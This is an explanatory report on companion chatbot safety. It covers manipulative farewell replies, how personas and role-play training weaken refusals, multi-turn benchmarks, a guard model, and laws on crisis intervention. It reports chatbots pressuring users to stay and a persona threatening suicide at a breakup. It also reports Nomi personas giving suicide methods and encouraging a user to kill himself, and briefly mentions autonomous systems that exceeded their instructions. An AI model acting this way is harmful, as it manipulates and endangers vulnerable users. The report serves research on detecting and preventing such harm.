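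In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing the manipulation in a fear-of-missing-out reply. In his own data, however, participants rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. They therefore noticed the manipulation at least somewhat when they read the exchange from outside, though the reply didn't put them off the app. People who notice it during a conversation may be better protected. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

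Participants' intention to leave is only a rough guide to what customers would do. They judged a single message from an invented company, and even the neutral farewell scored 46.

### Whether companies design these replies

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companion apps turn intimacy into a commodity through "emotionally manipulative design". The farewell study similarly takes Flourish's clean result as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behavior. But it leaves to future research how the manipulative replies arise and whether the designers know how common they are.

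A reply alone doesn't show why the chatbot produced it. One possible source is an instruction in the character card, which on Character.AI is often written by another user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman's Character.AI boyfriend was a user-made character based on a mentally ill man in a book she hadn't read. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. The character's origin in the book may explain that threat better than the company's business goals do.

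Replika's 31% is harder to blame on users, because the company supplies the companion. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an analysis of how chatbots answer vulnerable users, found that Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI's replies followed no dominant pattern, probably because they came from so many characters. A researcher could therefore count clingy farewells for each character on Character.AI. If a few characters produced most of them, the likely cause would be those characters' cards. If nearly all characters produced them at a similar rate, the likely cause would be the shared model or an instruction that the company adds to every chat.

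Training on engagement may be another source of manipulative farewells, since Chai's published reward penalized the last replies before a user left. But of the five apps that produced such farewells, Chai did so least often. This is evidence against a simple link between rewarding longer conversations and manipulative farewells, but it isn't conclusive. Chai may have changed its training since 2023, and the researchers reached its chatbots through a programming interface that may not have used the same models as the app. A better test would compare the same model's farewells before and after engagement training.

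The mix of tactics also looks poorly optimized. Premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common in the apps and the least effective in the experiment. If companies had tuned these replies to get more messages after a goodbye, fear of missing out should have been far more common than 16%. (Emotional neglect might work better on users who are already attached.)

The direct gain would be small in any case. Suppose that users say goodbye in 20% of conversations, that 37.4% of the replies are manipulative, and that each of those adds 1.5 messages, roughly the average across the five tactics tested:

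0.20 × 0.374 × 1.5 ≈ 0.11 extra messages per conversation

That is about one extra message for every nine conversations. A company wanting longer conversations would probably find easier ways to get them.

Imitation could also produce these replies without anyone intending it. Lovers in novels beg each other to stay, and the training data of a model trained on fiction or online role-play will include many such scenes. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a romantic companion on ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers mainly as a general assistant. When he mentioned being tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A romantic role can apparently lead a model to produce such replies without a companion platform, though a single case can't rule out an effect of training on users' reactions. To test for imitation, researchers could give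 the same card to a model that had never been trained on users' behavior. If its replies contained pleas to stay just as often, neither engagement training nor a hidden company instruction would be needed to explain them.

Flourish's result fits all of these explanations, because a wellness app probably has different instructions and training, and a persona more like a counselor than a lover. The result shows that a company can avoid clingy farewells, but not that the other companies intended theirs.

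Proof of deliberate design would require evidence from inside the companies, such as an instruction to delay departing users or records of a test that compared farewell replies by how long people stayed. None of the five companies appears to have published such evidence.

Notifications are better evidence of a deliberate choice. Another participant in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent messages to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" A model may have written the messages, but the company had to build software to send them to someone who wasn't using the app.

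Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 volunteers, recruited largely online, and found similar behavior in real relationships, some more than a year long. The interviews support the farewell study but don't replicate it, because such a sample can't show how common the behavior is. No independent team appears to have repeated the audit or the experiments in 2026.

Companies could reduce the problem without first determining its cause. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends letting conversations end naturally and ensuring that the chatbot shows no jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves. Most US state bills on chatbot safety instead focus on disclosure, according to Karpas, including regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy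 and Technology, told her that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they react. The farewell experiments support Luria's point, since participants knew that Jessie was an AI and many still took care not to be rude to it.

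## Tests that separate the persona from the model

The apps in the farewell study differed in their characters, models and filters, so the study couldn't show which of these produced the pleas to stay. To separate the persona's effect from the model's, researchers can test several character cards on one model, or one card on several models. Doing both also shows whether the card's effect depends on the model.

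Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers send 100 identical messages to each combination of two cards and two models, and count the unsafe replies.

| | Jealous card | Gentle card |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 6 | 3 |

Replacing the jealous card with the gentle one prevents 30 unsafe replies on model A, the weaker model, but only 3 on model B. Replacing model A with model B prevents 34 unsafe replies with the jealous card and 7 with the gentle one. In this example, the effect of changing the card depends on the model, and vice versa.

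No published study appears to have filled in such a table for companion chatbots and vulnerable users. Several studies cover parts of it.

### Sixteen platforms and ten ordinary models

The largest comparison is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. It covers 16 platforms where users create characters for each other, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. It leaves out Replika because Replika offers each user a single companion.

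The researchers took 5,000 questions from an existing safety test with 16 categories, such as fraud, defamation and illegal activities. On each platform they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing. Each character answered 50 questions, so each group of 100 went through the full set once. Every question started a new chat. Some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes, so the researchers asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together.

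A model trained to assess safety rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. It agreed with the researchers on 85% of the 500 answers they labelled by hand. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% when the researchers asked them the same questions directly. The rating model made too few errors to explain that gap.

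The platforms' rates of unsafe responses ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland, and Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. All ten ordinary models stayed below 25%. The difference was especially large for questions that invited prejudice or false beliefs, which the ordinary models almost never answered unsafely and the typical platform failed about 60% of the time. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content failed 46% of the questions about it.

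These figures can't show how much the personas contributed, because the platforms' characters differed from the ordinary models in more than having a character to play. Besides a character card, they had any instructions and filters the company added, and they often ran on a model that the company had retrained for role-play or for fewer restrictions. To isolate the persona, the researchers would have had to give the same cards to a model such as GPT-4o, which is difficult because most platforms don't publish the full character definitions. They could have tested the same characters with a different model only on platforms that let users choose one.

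Wei and colleagues suspect that the platforms lack ways to refuse harmful requests. Refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers on the platforms than from the ordinary models. JanitorAI, at 28%, was the main exception. But a model can apparently be fairly safe without refusing much, since refusals also made up less than 10% of the safe answers from two of Meta's Llama models, which were still much safer than any platform.

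The 65.1% also doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. The researchers chose the harder questions in the test, and most users never ask a companion how to commit fraud. None of the 16 categories is specifically about suicide or the user's relationship with the persona.

### Which characters were less safe

Comparing characters on the same platform comes closer to holding the model fixed. Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores, then used a language model to label the characters' traits from their public profiles.

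| Trait of the character | Unsafe answers compared with the platform's average |
|---|---|
| Villain, gang member or sex worker | more than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points higher |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points lower |

With only 50 questions per character, luck alone would move a typical score by about 7 points:

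√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.067

The scores varied more than that on every platform, so the characters really did differ. This is good evidence that personas affect safety, although some platforms may run different characters on different models. The effects of individual traits can't simply be added together because the traits overlap. A villain, for example, is often cruel and dislikes the user.

Readers of fiction may want a villain to be insulting. The researchers were more concerned that criminal characters also gave advice on real fraud and other crimes, which can harm people outside the story.

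Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest difference was about 10 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. They didn't test this, and popular characters may differ in other ways, such as how often they are villains.

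Differences between characters explain only a small part of the gap in unsafe answers between these platforms and ordinary models. A humble character on an average platform would still give unsafe answers to about 55% of the questions, three times the ordinary models' rate. But every character on these platforms has some persona, so comparing characters can't show how having a persona at all affects a model.

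The researchers also trained software to predict unsafe characters from their traits. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, though they made the task easier by leaving out characters that were only slightly less safe than average. A platform could use the prediction to warn a card's writer before publishing the card. Chai's screening is more direct because it samples a new persona's actual replies.

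### Adding a persona to the same model

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared the same models with and without a persona. At the start of a conversation, the models with a persona answered harmful requests more often. They also refused harmless requests more often, particularly requests for information about public figures or fictional people. A persona can therefore make a model less safe without any retraining, but it doesn't simply disable its safety training.

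As the conversations went on, all the models refused harmful requests more often, and those with a persona behaved more like those without one, possibly because the card became a smaller part of the text the model takes into account. A companion platform would probably try to prevent this fading, since users complain when a character stops sounding like itself. If it succeeded, it might also preserve the persona's effect on safety.

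### Retraining a model to play a role

Many platforms not only write a character card but also train the model on dialogue in character. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how this training affects safety. They trained 95 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, each on the dialogue of one character. The original model refused 98.46% of a set of harmful requests, while the role-play versions refused 74.78% on average.

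The title refers to Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. In the paper's opening example, the model adopts his playful tone and uses it to justify a harmful answer. A likeable character therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though villains were worse. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, while those trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking and as Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

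Zhao and colleagues also trained ten of the characters on three different models. The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model refused across three sets of requests. The last column is for the researchers' own training method.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After the safer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
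| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The three models were similarly safe before the role-play training, but training on the same characters lowered Llama's safety score by 22 points and Gemma's by only 7. A platform that tested its models only before this training would have missed most of the difference.

This study comes closest to comparing the effects of persona and model. After ordinary training, the three models' average refusal rates differed by 18 points, while the rates for individual characters differed by about 70. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the 70 points separate the two most extreme of ten characters, and averages over ten characters naturally vary less. More importantly, each character had its own retrained model, so changing the persona also changed the model. A platform that uses one model to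 play thousands of characters might see smaller differences between them.

The safer method, which the researchers call SaRFT, looks for the training examples most likely to weaken the model's safety. It gives each example, a request x with an in-character reply y, two scores:

role score = log [P(y | x, role description) ÷ P(y | x)]

risk score = log [P(y | x, role description and unsafe instructions) ÷ P(y | x)]

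Here P is the probability that the original model would write the reply. If the risk score is higher, the reply fits an unsafe version of the character better than the character itself, and the method flags it. The model still learns from all the examples, but for flagged ones, training also penalizes it for moving away from what the original model would have written. The method flagged about 41% of the examples for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 20% for Hawking.

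On Llama, penalizing departures from the model's original behavior on selected training examples recovered about two thirds of the lost refusals without making the role-play worse. But the selection accounts for less of the gain than the paper suggests. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen examples still raised the refusal rate from 73.0% to 82.9%, about 70% of the improvement from selected examples. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by applying the penalty to a random part of the training data.

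Refusal rates are also an incomplete measure for a companion. Someone who mentions suicide needs a caring reply and a way to reach help, so a model that only refuses to discuss it would fail them. The researchers measured role-play by how closely the wording matched reference answers, which is a weak measure of whether a persona is good company. They tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

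### What villains teach a model

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, kept the model fixed and varied the share of its training dialogue that came from villains. They identified 21 villains among the same 95 characters and raised their share of the data in steps from 0% to 50%. With each increase, the model's knowledge of its characters and imitation of their style improved, but its scores for avoiding offensive and prejudiced content fell.

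The safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they measure whether the model recognizes offensive content more than what it would write to a user. The result still matters for platforms that train on their users' conversations. If villains are popular, their dialogue will make up much of the training data, and the resulting change in the model could affect the gentle characters too.

Tang and colleagues' remedy has the model set one target for safety and another for role-play before each reply. The model learns to give safety more weight when a question fits a villain's dangerous side, such as when a user asks a bomber character about explosives, and to stay in character otherwise. On Llama 3, the full method raised the average safety score from 0.55 to 0.65 out of 1 and slightly improved role-play. On a larger Mistral model, safety also rose, but role-play fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

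*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranked models by how well they played villains and found that those known for strong safety training, such as Anthropic's Claude models, did worse than their general ability would suggest. These models often played scheming characters as impulsive and angry, perhaps because safety training discourages deception more than open aggression. A company that wants convincing villains therefore has a commercial reason to choose a model with weaker safety training, and that same model would also play its romantic partners.

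### Ten models with the same cards

Liao and colleagues compared models more directly, by giving ten of them the same cards, simulated users and scenarios. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the character actually did the harmful thing the scenario was designed to test, such as encouraging self-harm or trying to control the user:

unsafe rate at K turns = unsafe conversations of K turns ÷ all completed conversations of K turns

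A turn is one message from the user and one reply. The average in the table covers conversations of one, three, five and seven turns.

| Model | One turn | Seven turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
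| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |

The models played the same cards without a companion platform's filter, so the differences must come mainly from the models. Under this kind of pressure, a platform using Qwen3-32B could cut unsafe seven-turn conversations from 58% to 5% by switching to GPT-5.6 Luna, without rewriting any characters. A model's developer is a poor guide to its safety, since OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini failed almost ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that retraining the new model for role-play would undo part of the improvement.

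The persona may still matter a lot. GPT-4o wrote each card to suit its simulated user's needs, so the set probably contains few characters as hostile as the villains in the role-play studies.

The researchers conclude that even the safest models remain vulnerable to harms specific to relationships. The five safest models failed 9.54% of the time on disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.37% on the other nine categories. But infidelity, such as a persona professing love for someone else, accounts for almost all of this gap. Without it, the average for the other three relationship harms is about 6.5%. Infidelity also accounts for more than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures. The overall rate counts all failures equally, and although a persona that flirts with someone else can hurt a user, few people would consider that as serious as encouraging suicide.

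### Why one question misses most failures

The average unsafe rate rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven. A single-turn test would also have ranked some models wrongly. For example, MiniMax-M3 looked slightly safer than GLM 5.3 Flash at one turn but failed almost twice as often at seven.

Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16.42% did so in the first reply, and 43.56% were still safe after the third. Wei and colleagues asked 5,000 separate questions, which could not have revealed failures that appear only in later replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* used simulated users on Replika and could detect these failures, but it tested far fewer situations.

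Longer conversations fail more often partly because they contain more replies, each of which can go wrong. If every reply from Qwen3-32B had the same independent 23.02% chance of being unsafe as in the one-turn test, the rate for seven turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.2302)⁷ ≈ 84%

The actual rate was 57.9%. For nine of the ten models, the seven-turn rate was lower than this calculation predicts, so the results don't show that a model becomes more dangerous with each reply. Some scenarios may be hard for a model and others easy, so that extra turns add few new failures. The risk per reply can fall while the risk over the whole conversation rises, so the study is also compatible with *Persistent Personas?*, in which models refused more harmful requests later on.

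The timing of the failures also depends on the simulated user. In the seven-turn test, 28.14% of conversations were unsafe, and 16.42% of those were unsafe at the first reply. That is about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations, less than half the 9.80% in the one-turn test. The simulated user may have raised the dangerous subject sooner when it had only one message. Some late failures may therefore be due to the user raising the subject late, not to the model becoming less cautious.

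A seven-turn conversation is far shorter than Pierre's six weeks with Eliza or Setzer's ten months on Character.AI. Nobody knows whether the unsafe rate would keep rising over such periods or level off, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash after five turns.

### How much the simulated user and the judge matter

The simulated user was given the target harm and instructed to press for it. In a smaller comparison with 130 scenarios and three tested models, Liao and colleagues tried four language models as the simulated user. The overall unsafe rate ranged from 5.13% to 18.65%, depending only on which of the four they used.

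The main study used the simulated user with the highest rate, but the largest differences between models seem reliable. GPT-4o mini was the least safe of the three models with every simulated user. Which of the other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, was safer depended on the user, so small differences near the top of the table mean little.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the conversations. On 390 of them, its agreement with human labels was 0.95, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It labeled 18.65% unsafe, and the human annotators 17.27%. Agreement was perfect for conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna but 0.79 for those with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the judge labeled 6.98% unsafe and the humans 4.65%. The judge was very good overall, but it may have overstated Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures in the main study.

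### A guard model trained on the failures

Liao and colleagues used the unsafe conversations to train a guard model, CompanionGuard. They cut each conversation off after the first unsafe reply and labelled it unsafe, then removed that reply to make a safe example. This teaches the guard model to recognize when a conversation becomes unsafe.

CompanionGuard identified the kind of harm far better than existing guard models did, but its advantage over general-purpose language models was smaller. Claude Sonnet 5, with only a written safety policy and no special training, correctly sorted 72.0% of the test examples into safe and unsafe, compared with 73.5% for CompanionGuard. The general models were much weaker at naming the harm. For self-harm and suicide, the three tested scored only 40 to 44 out of 100, although they may have flagged some of these replies under another category.

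The published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones. The second figure would be a serious problem on a platform where most replies are harmless. Suppose, with an invented rate, that 100 of every 10,000 replies are unsafe:

unsafe replies caught = 74% × 100 = 74

safe replies wrongly flagged = 27% × 9,900 ≈ 2,670

Only about 1 in 37 flagged replies would be unsafe. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because the safe examples in the test came from conversations that were about to go wrong and were unusually hard to judge. Even so, a platform would need to test this guard model on ordinary chats before letting it block replies. The platform could still use the model to choose conversations for a slower, more accurate check.

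CompanionGuard was also trained and tested on conversations written by language models, and it did worse on real ones. On 2,123 Replika conversations that users had shared on Reddit, it scored 41.5 for identifying the kind of harm, down from 68.3 on the synthetic test. The guard model it was built from scored 23.3 on the same Replika conversations. On another set of 1,391 real companion conversations, CompanionGuard scored 19.1, barely above the base model's 17.3.

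The Replika conversations come from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), which used them to test 20 language models as judges. The stronger models were accurate overall and good at detecting explicit harm, but they had trouble recognizing manipulation and flagged harmless conversations as unsafe.

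## Nomi and the laws on crisis intervention

When a guard model flags a conversation about suicide, the platform can leave the reply to the persona, add a crisis message or make the persona break character. Glimpse AI, the small company behind the companion app Nomi, preferred to leave it to the persona. In early 2025, two of its chatbots told a user to kill himself. Lawmakers in California, New York and China have since required companies to do more than rely on the persona's reply.

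### Two test conversations

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota who was not suicidal, tests the limits of chatbots and performs the conversations on his show. Guo (2025) reports in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* that he had spent five months talking to Erin, a Nomi persona he had set up as a romantic partner. He then invented a story in which another woman shot Erin dead, and told it to speak to him from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where it was, Erin agreed that he should. After he spelled out that this would mean killing himself, Erin still approved, suggested methods and, when he asked for encouragement, told him directly to do it.

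A model trained for role-play might have treated all this as part of the story, so Nowatzki tried again with a new persona, Crystal, on the default settings. By his account, he talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and Crystal recommended methods within six messages. He had also turned on a feature that lets Nomi's personas message users first. The next day he found two new messages. One said, "I fully support your decision." The other told him that he was brave and shouldn't second-guess himself.

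The second conversation is stronger evidence about the cause, because Crystal failed without an afterlife story or a customized character. That points to the underlying model, Nomi's default persona or both. The company had also built the feature that sent the messages, and no safeguard stopped them. But one man ran both tests, and he was looking for a failure. Other users had reported similar conversations on Nomi's Discord server since 2023. In one, a persona joined a suicide pact, then backed down when the user pressed it.

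These replies were much easier to detect than the last published exchange between Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys persona. According to Guo, Character.AI argued in court that Setzer's final conversation did not mention suicide. Nowatzki's conversations mentioned it openly, so even a basic keyword filter should have caught them.

### When a persona should break character

Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI to make its chatbot stop the conversation whenever suicide came up, or at least include a hotline number with each reply. A support specialist answered that the company cared about suicide awareness but didn't want to "put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". A representative later told Guo that word blocks and blanket refusals "have severe consequences of their own". The company's approach was to teach its AI to listen and care.

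The first answer is weak, because blocking a language model's reply does not harm the model. The second deserves more attention, because someone who finally confides in a companion and gets a form message may feel rejected and stop talking. Replika users described its scripted refusals in similar terms in 2023. A reply in character can also help. Jaswant Singh Chail gave up his attack at Windsor after remembering that his Replika had told him his purpose was to live.

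This argument supports caring replies, but Erin and Crystal encouraged suicide. The representative suggested that "malicious users" could get around the chatbot's good instincts. That doesn't explain Crystal's messages, which arrived while Nowatzki was away from the app. Glimpse AI did not respond when Guo asked about them.

A persona can also express concern and give a hotline number in the same reply, so a platform doesn't have to choose between warmth and interruption. If the model can't do this reliably, the platform can switch to a safer model, as Chai says it now does.

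Replika offers little evidence on whether crisis messages work. It sends a hotline link to users who seem suicidal, according to 404 Media, and has promoted a very favorable study of its effects on self-harm. The study relied on a questionnaire, and answers from people who had both the companion and the link can't show which helped. A better study would randomly assign users to receive a caring reply with or without a hotline message, with counselors monitoring both groups.

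The disagreement is partly about how sure a platform must be before it interrupts. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, B the benefit of interrupting someone who is, and C the harm of interrupting someone who isn't. Interrupting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the platform should interrupt at any probability above about 2%. If scripted messages drive people away, so that the benefit is only five times the harm, the threshold rises to about 17%. Glimpse AI's objection therefore supports writing better crisis messages and letting some ambiguous remarks pass without interrupting, but it is a poor reason to stay in character after a user has plainly said he means to kill himself.

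### California's SB 243

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025) on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not customer service bots or certain video game characters and voice assistants.

The company must display a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. This duty applies to the platform, so the persona can still claim to be human while the notice is displayed.

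A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The referral is a platform safeguard. The company may choose whether to prevent harmful content through the model or a filter.

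SB 243 does not require the persona to break character. It would have required Nomi to show a user like Nowatzki a hotline number, but a company might do that in the evening and still send Crystal's messages the next morning if its protocol did not cover notifications. The messages would be strong evidence of a bad protocol, but the law sets no standard for how well a protocol must work. Read literally, the word "content" could also discourage a company from letting its persona ask a user directly about suicide, which is often the right response.

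If a company knows that a user is a minor, its platform must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours of continuing use. The company must also take reasonable measures, involving the model or its filters, to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These protections have large gaps. Someone who uses Character.AI for the average two hours a day would never see the three-hour reminder. Written sexual role-play may be allowed if the persona doesn't tell the minor to do anything in real life. A company with poor age checks knows of fewer minors, so the protections cover fewer of them. The law also requires every platform to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

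From 1 July 2027, companies that operate the platforms must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, stating how many crisis referrals they made and describing their protocols. The office will publish the data. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill also required outside audits and counts of suicidal thoughts, including those the chatbot had prompted.

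Those counts could have exposed a dangerous model or persona. The number of referrals is much less informative because it leaves out the people the software missed. A company that made 9,000 referrals might have reached 90% of 10,000 suicidal users, or 9% of 100,000. SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on them, as the Daily Journal points out.

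Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. These lawsuits could affect every layer, but only by enforcing the duties above. Someone who became dependent on a persona would need another legal basis, such as the product liability claims Megan Garcia brought over her son's death.

### New York's two laws

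New York's first companion law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Unlike SB 243, it also requires them to notify every user, adult or child, that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear when a conversation starts, though no more than once a day, and every three hours after that.

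Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and regulates the persona directly. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not imply that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship, flatter the user, or encourage secrecy or isolation. A persona like Daenerys could hardly exist on a minor's account under these rules. The chatbot also may not endorse or facilitate suicide, which concerns the model and its filters.

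Companies must establish that a user is an adult before offering these features, and can't rely on the user's word. This duty closes much of the gap that SB 243 leaves for companies that don't check ages.

Article 48 also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticized its "vague language", according to Geo.tv's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, similarly asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The objection is fair when applied to flattery, which the law doesn't define, but much weaker when applied to encouraging suicide.

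One of the twelve bans could hinder crisis detection. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a persona from exploiting what a teenager confided earlier. But crisis detection may also require those earlier messages, and it is unclear whether a separate guard model could still use them. The attorney general can issue rules and could clarify this.

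### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Chinese policy discussions had often cited the Character.AI case, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

China's rules require more in a crisis than the American laws do. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that a chatbot must calm a user who shows extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. If a life is in danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The calming reply depends on the model, while the intervention is a platform safeguard. The draft also required companies to escalate to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate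 AI companion addiction?*. The final text, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), does not include this requirement.

Under a rule like this, Chai might have had to call Claire, the wife of the Belgian man who confided in Eliza. That could have saved him. The rule could also put users at risk if the contact is the person they fear, and some people would stop confiding in a chatbot that might call their family.

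The rules also restrict personas and model behavior. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and their chatbots may not encourage or glorify self-harm, which would cover Crystal's messages. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Depending on how regulators interpret this requirement, it could apply to many of the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The platform must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

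Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with the earlier laws in New York and California. She argued that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. This describes SB 243 and Article 47 well, but Article 48 has since brought New York closer to China on minors.

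The laws also differ in who can enforce them:

| Law | Who can enforce it | Main financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | People injured by a violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's Article 47 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's Article 48 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| China's rules | Government regulators | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

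The largest fine under China's rules would be about 1.5% of what Replika earned in a month in early 2023. Regulators can also shut down a service, which is a much stronger threat. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

### Later state and federal action

In September 2026, California passed another law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News. An audit could cover all three layers if auditors can test the personas and the model as well as the safeguards. The state's new child safety laws also limit chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids*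 (2026) lists Georgia, Oregon and Washington among the states with laws similar to New York's.

No case under SB 243 or Article 47 appears to have been reported by December 2026. States have instead relied on older consumer protection laws, as eight of them did when they sued OpenAI in October.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It sent questions to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to the companies behind Chai, Replika or Nomi. The questions concern all three layers: how companies make money from engagement, approve characters, generate replies, and test for harm before and after release.

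The inquiry is a study and imposes no duties on the companies. Such studies often take years to produce a report, according to DLA Piper (2025), and this one does not appear to have produced one yet. The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, at least partly because autonomous systems exceeded their instructions. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports no findings so far.

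The federal government has also discouraged states from regulating AI, including through an executive order. The order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, but it creates uncertainty until courts rule on it.

### Whether any law restricts training for engagement

SB 243 and Article 47 don't restrict what a company may train its models to achieve. Both laws would have allowed Chai to use its 2023 reward for continued conversation, as long as it displayed the required notices and maintained a crisis protocol.

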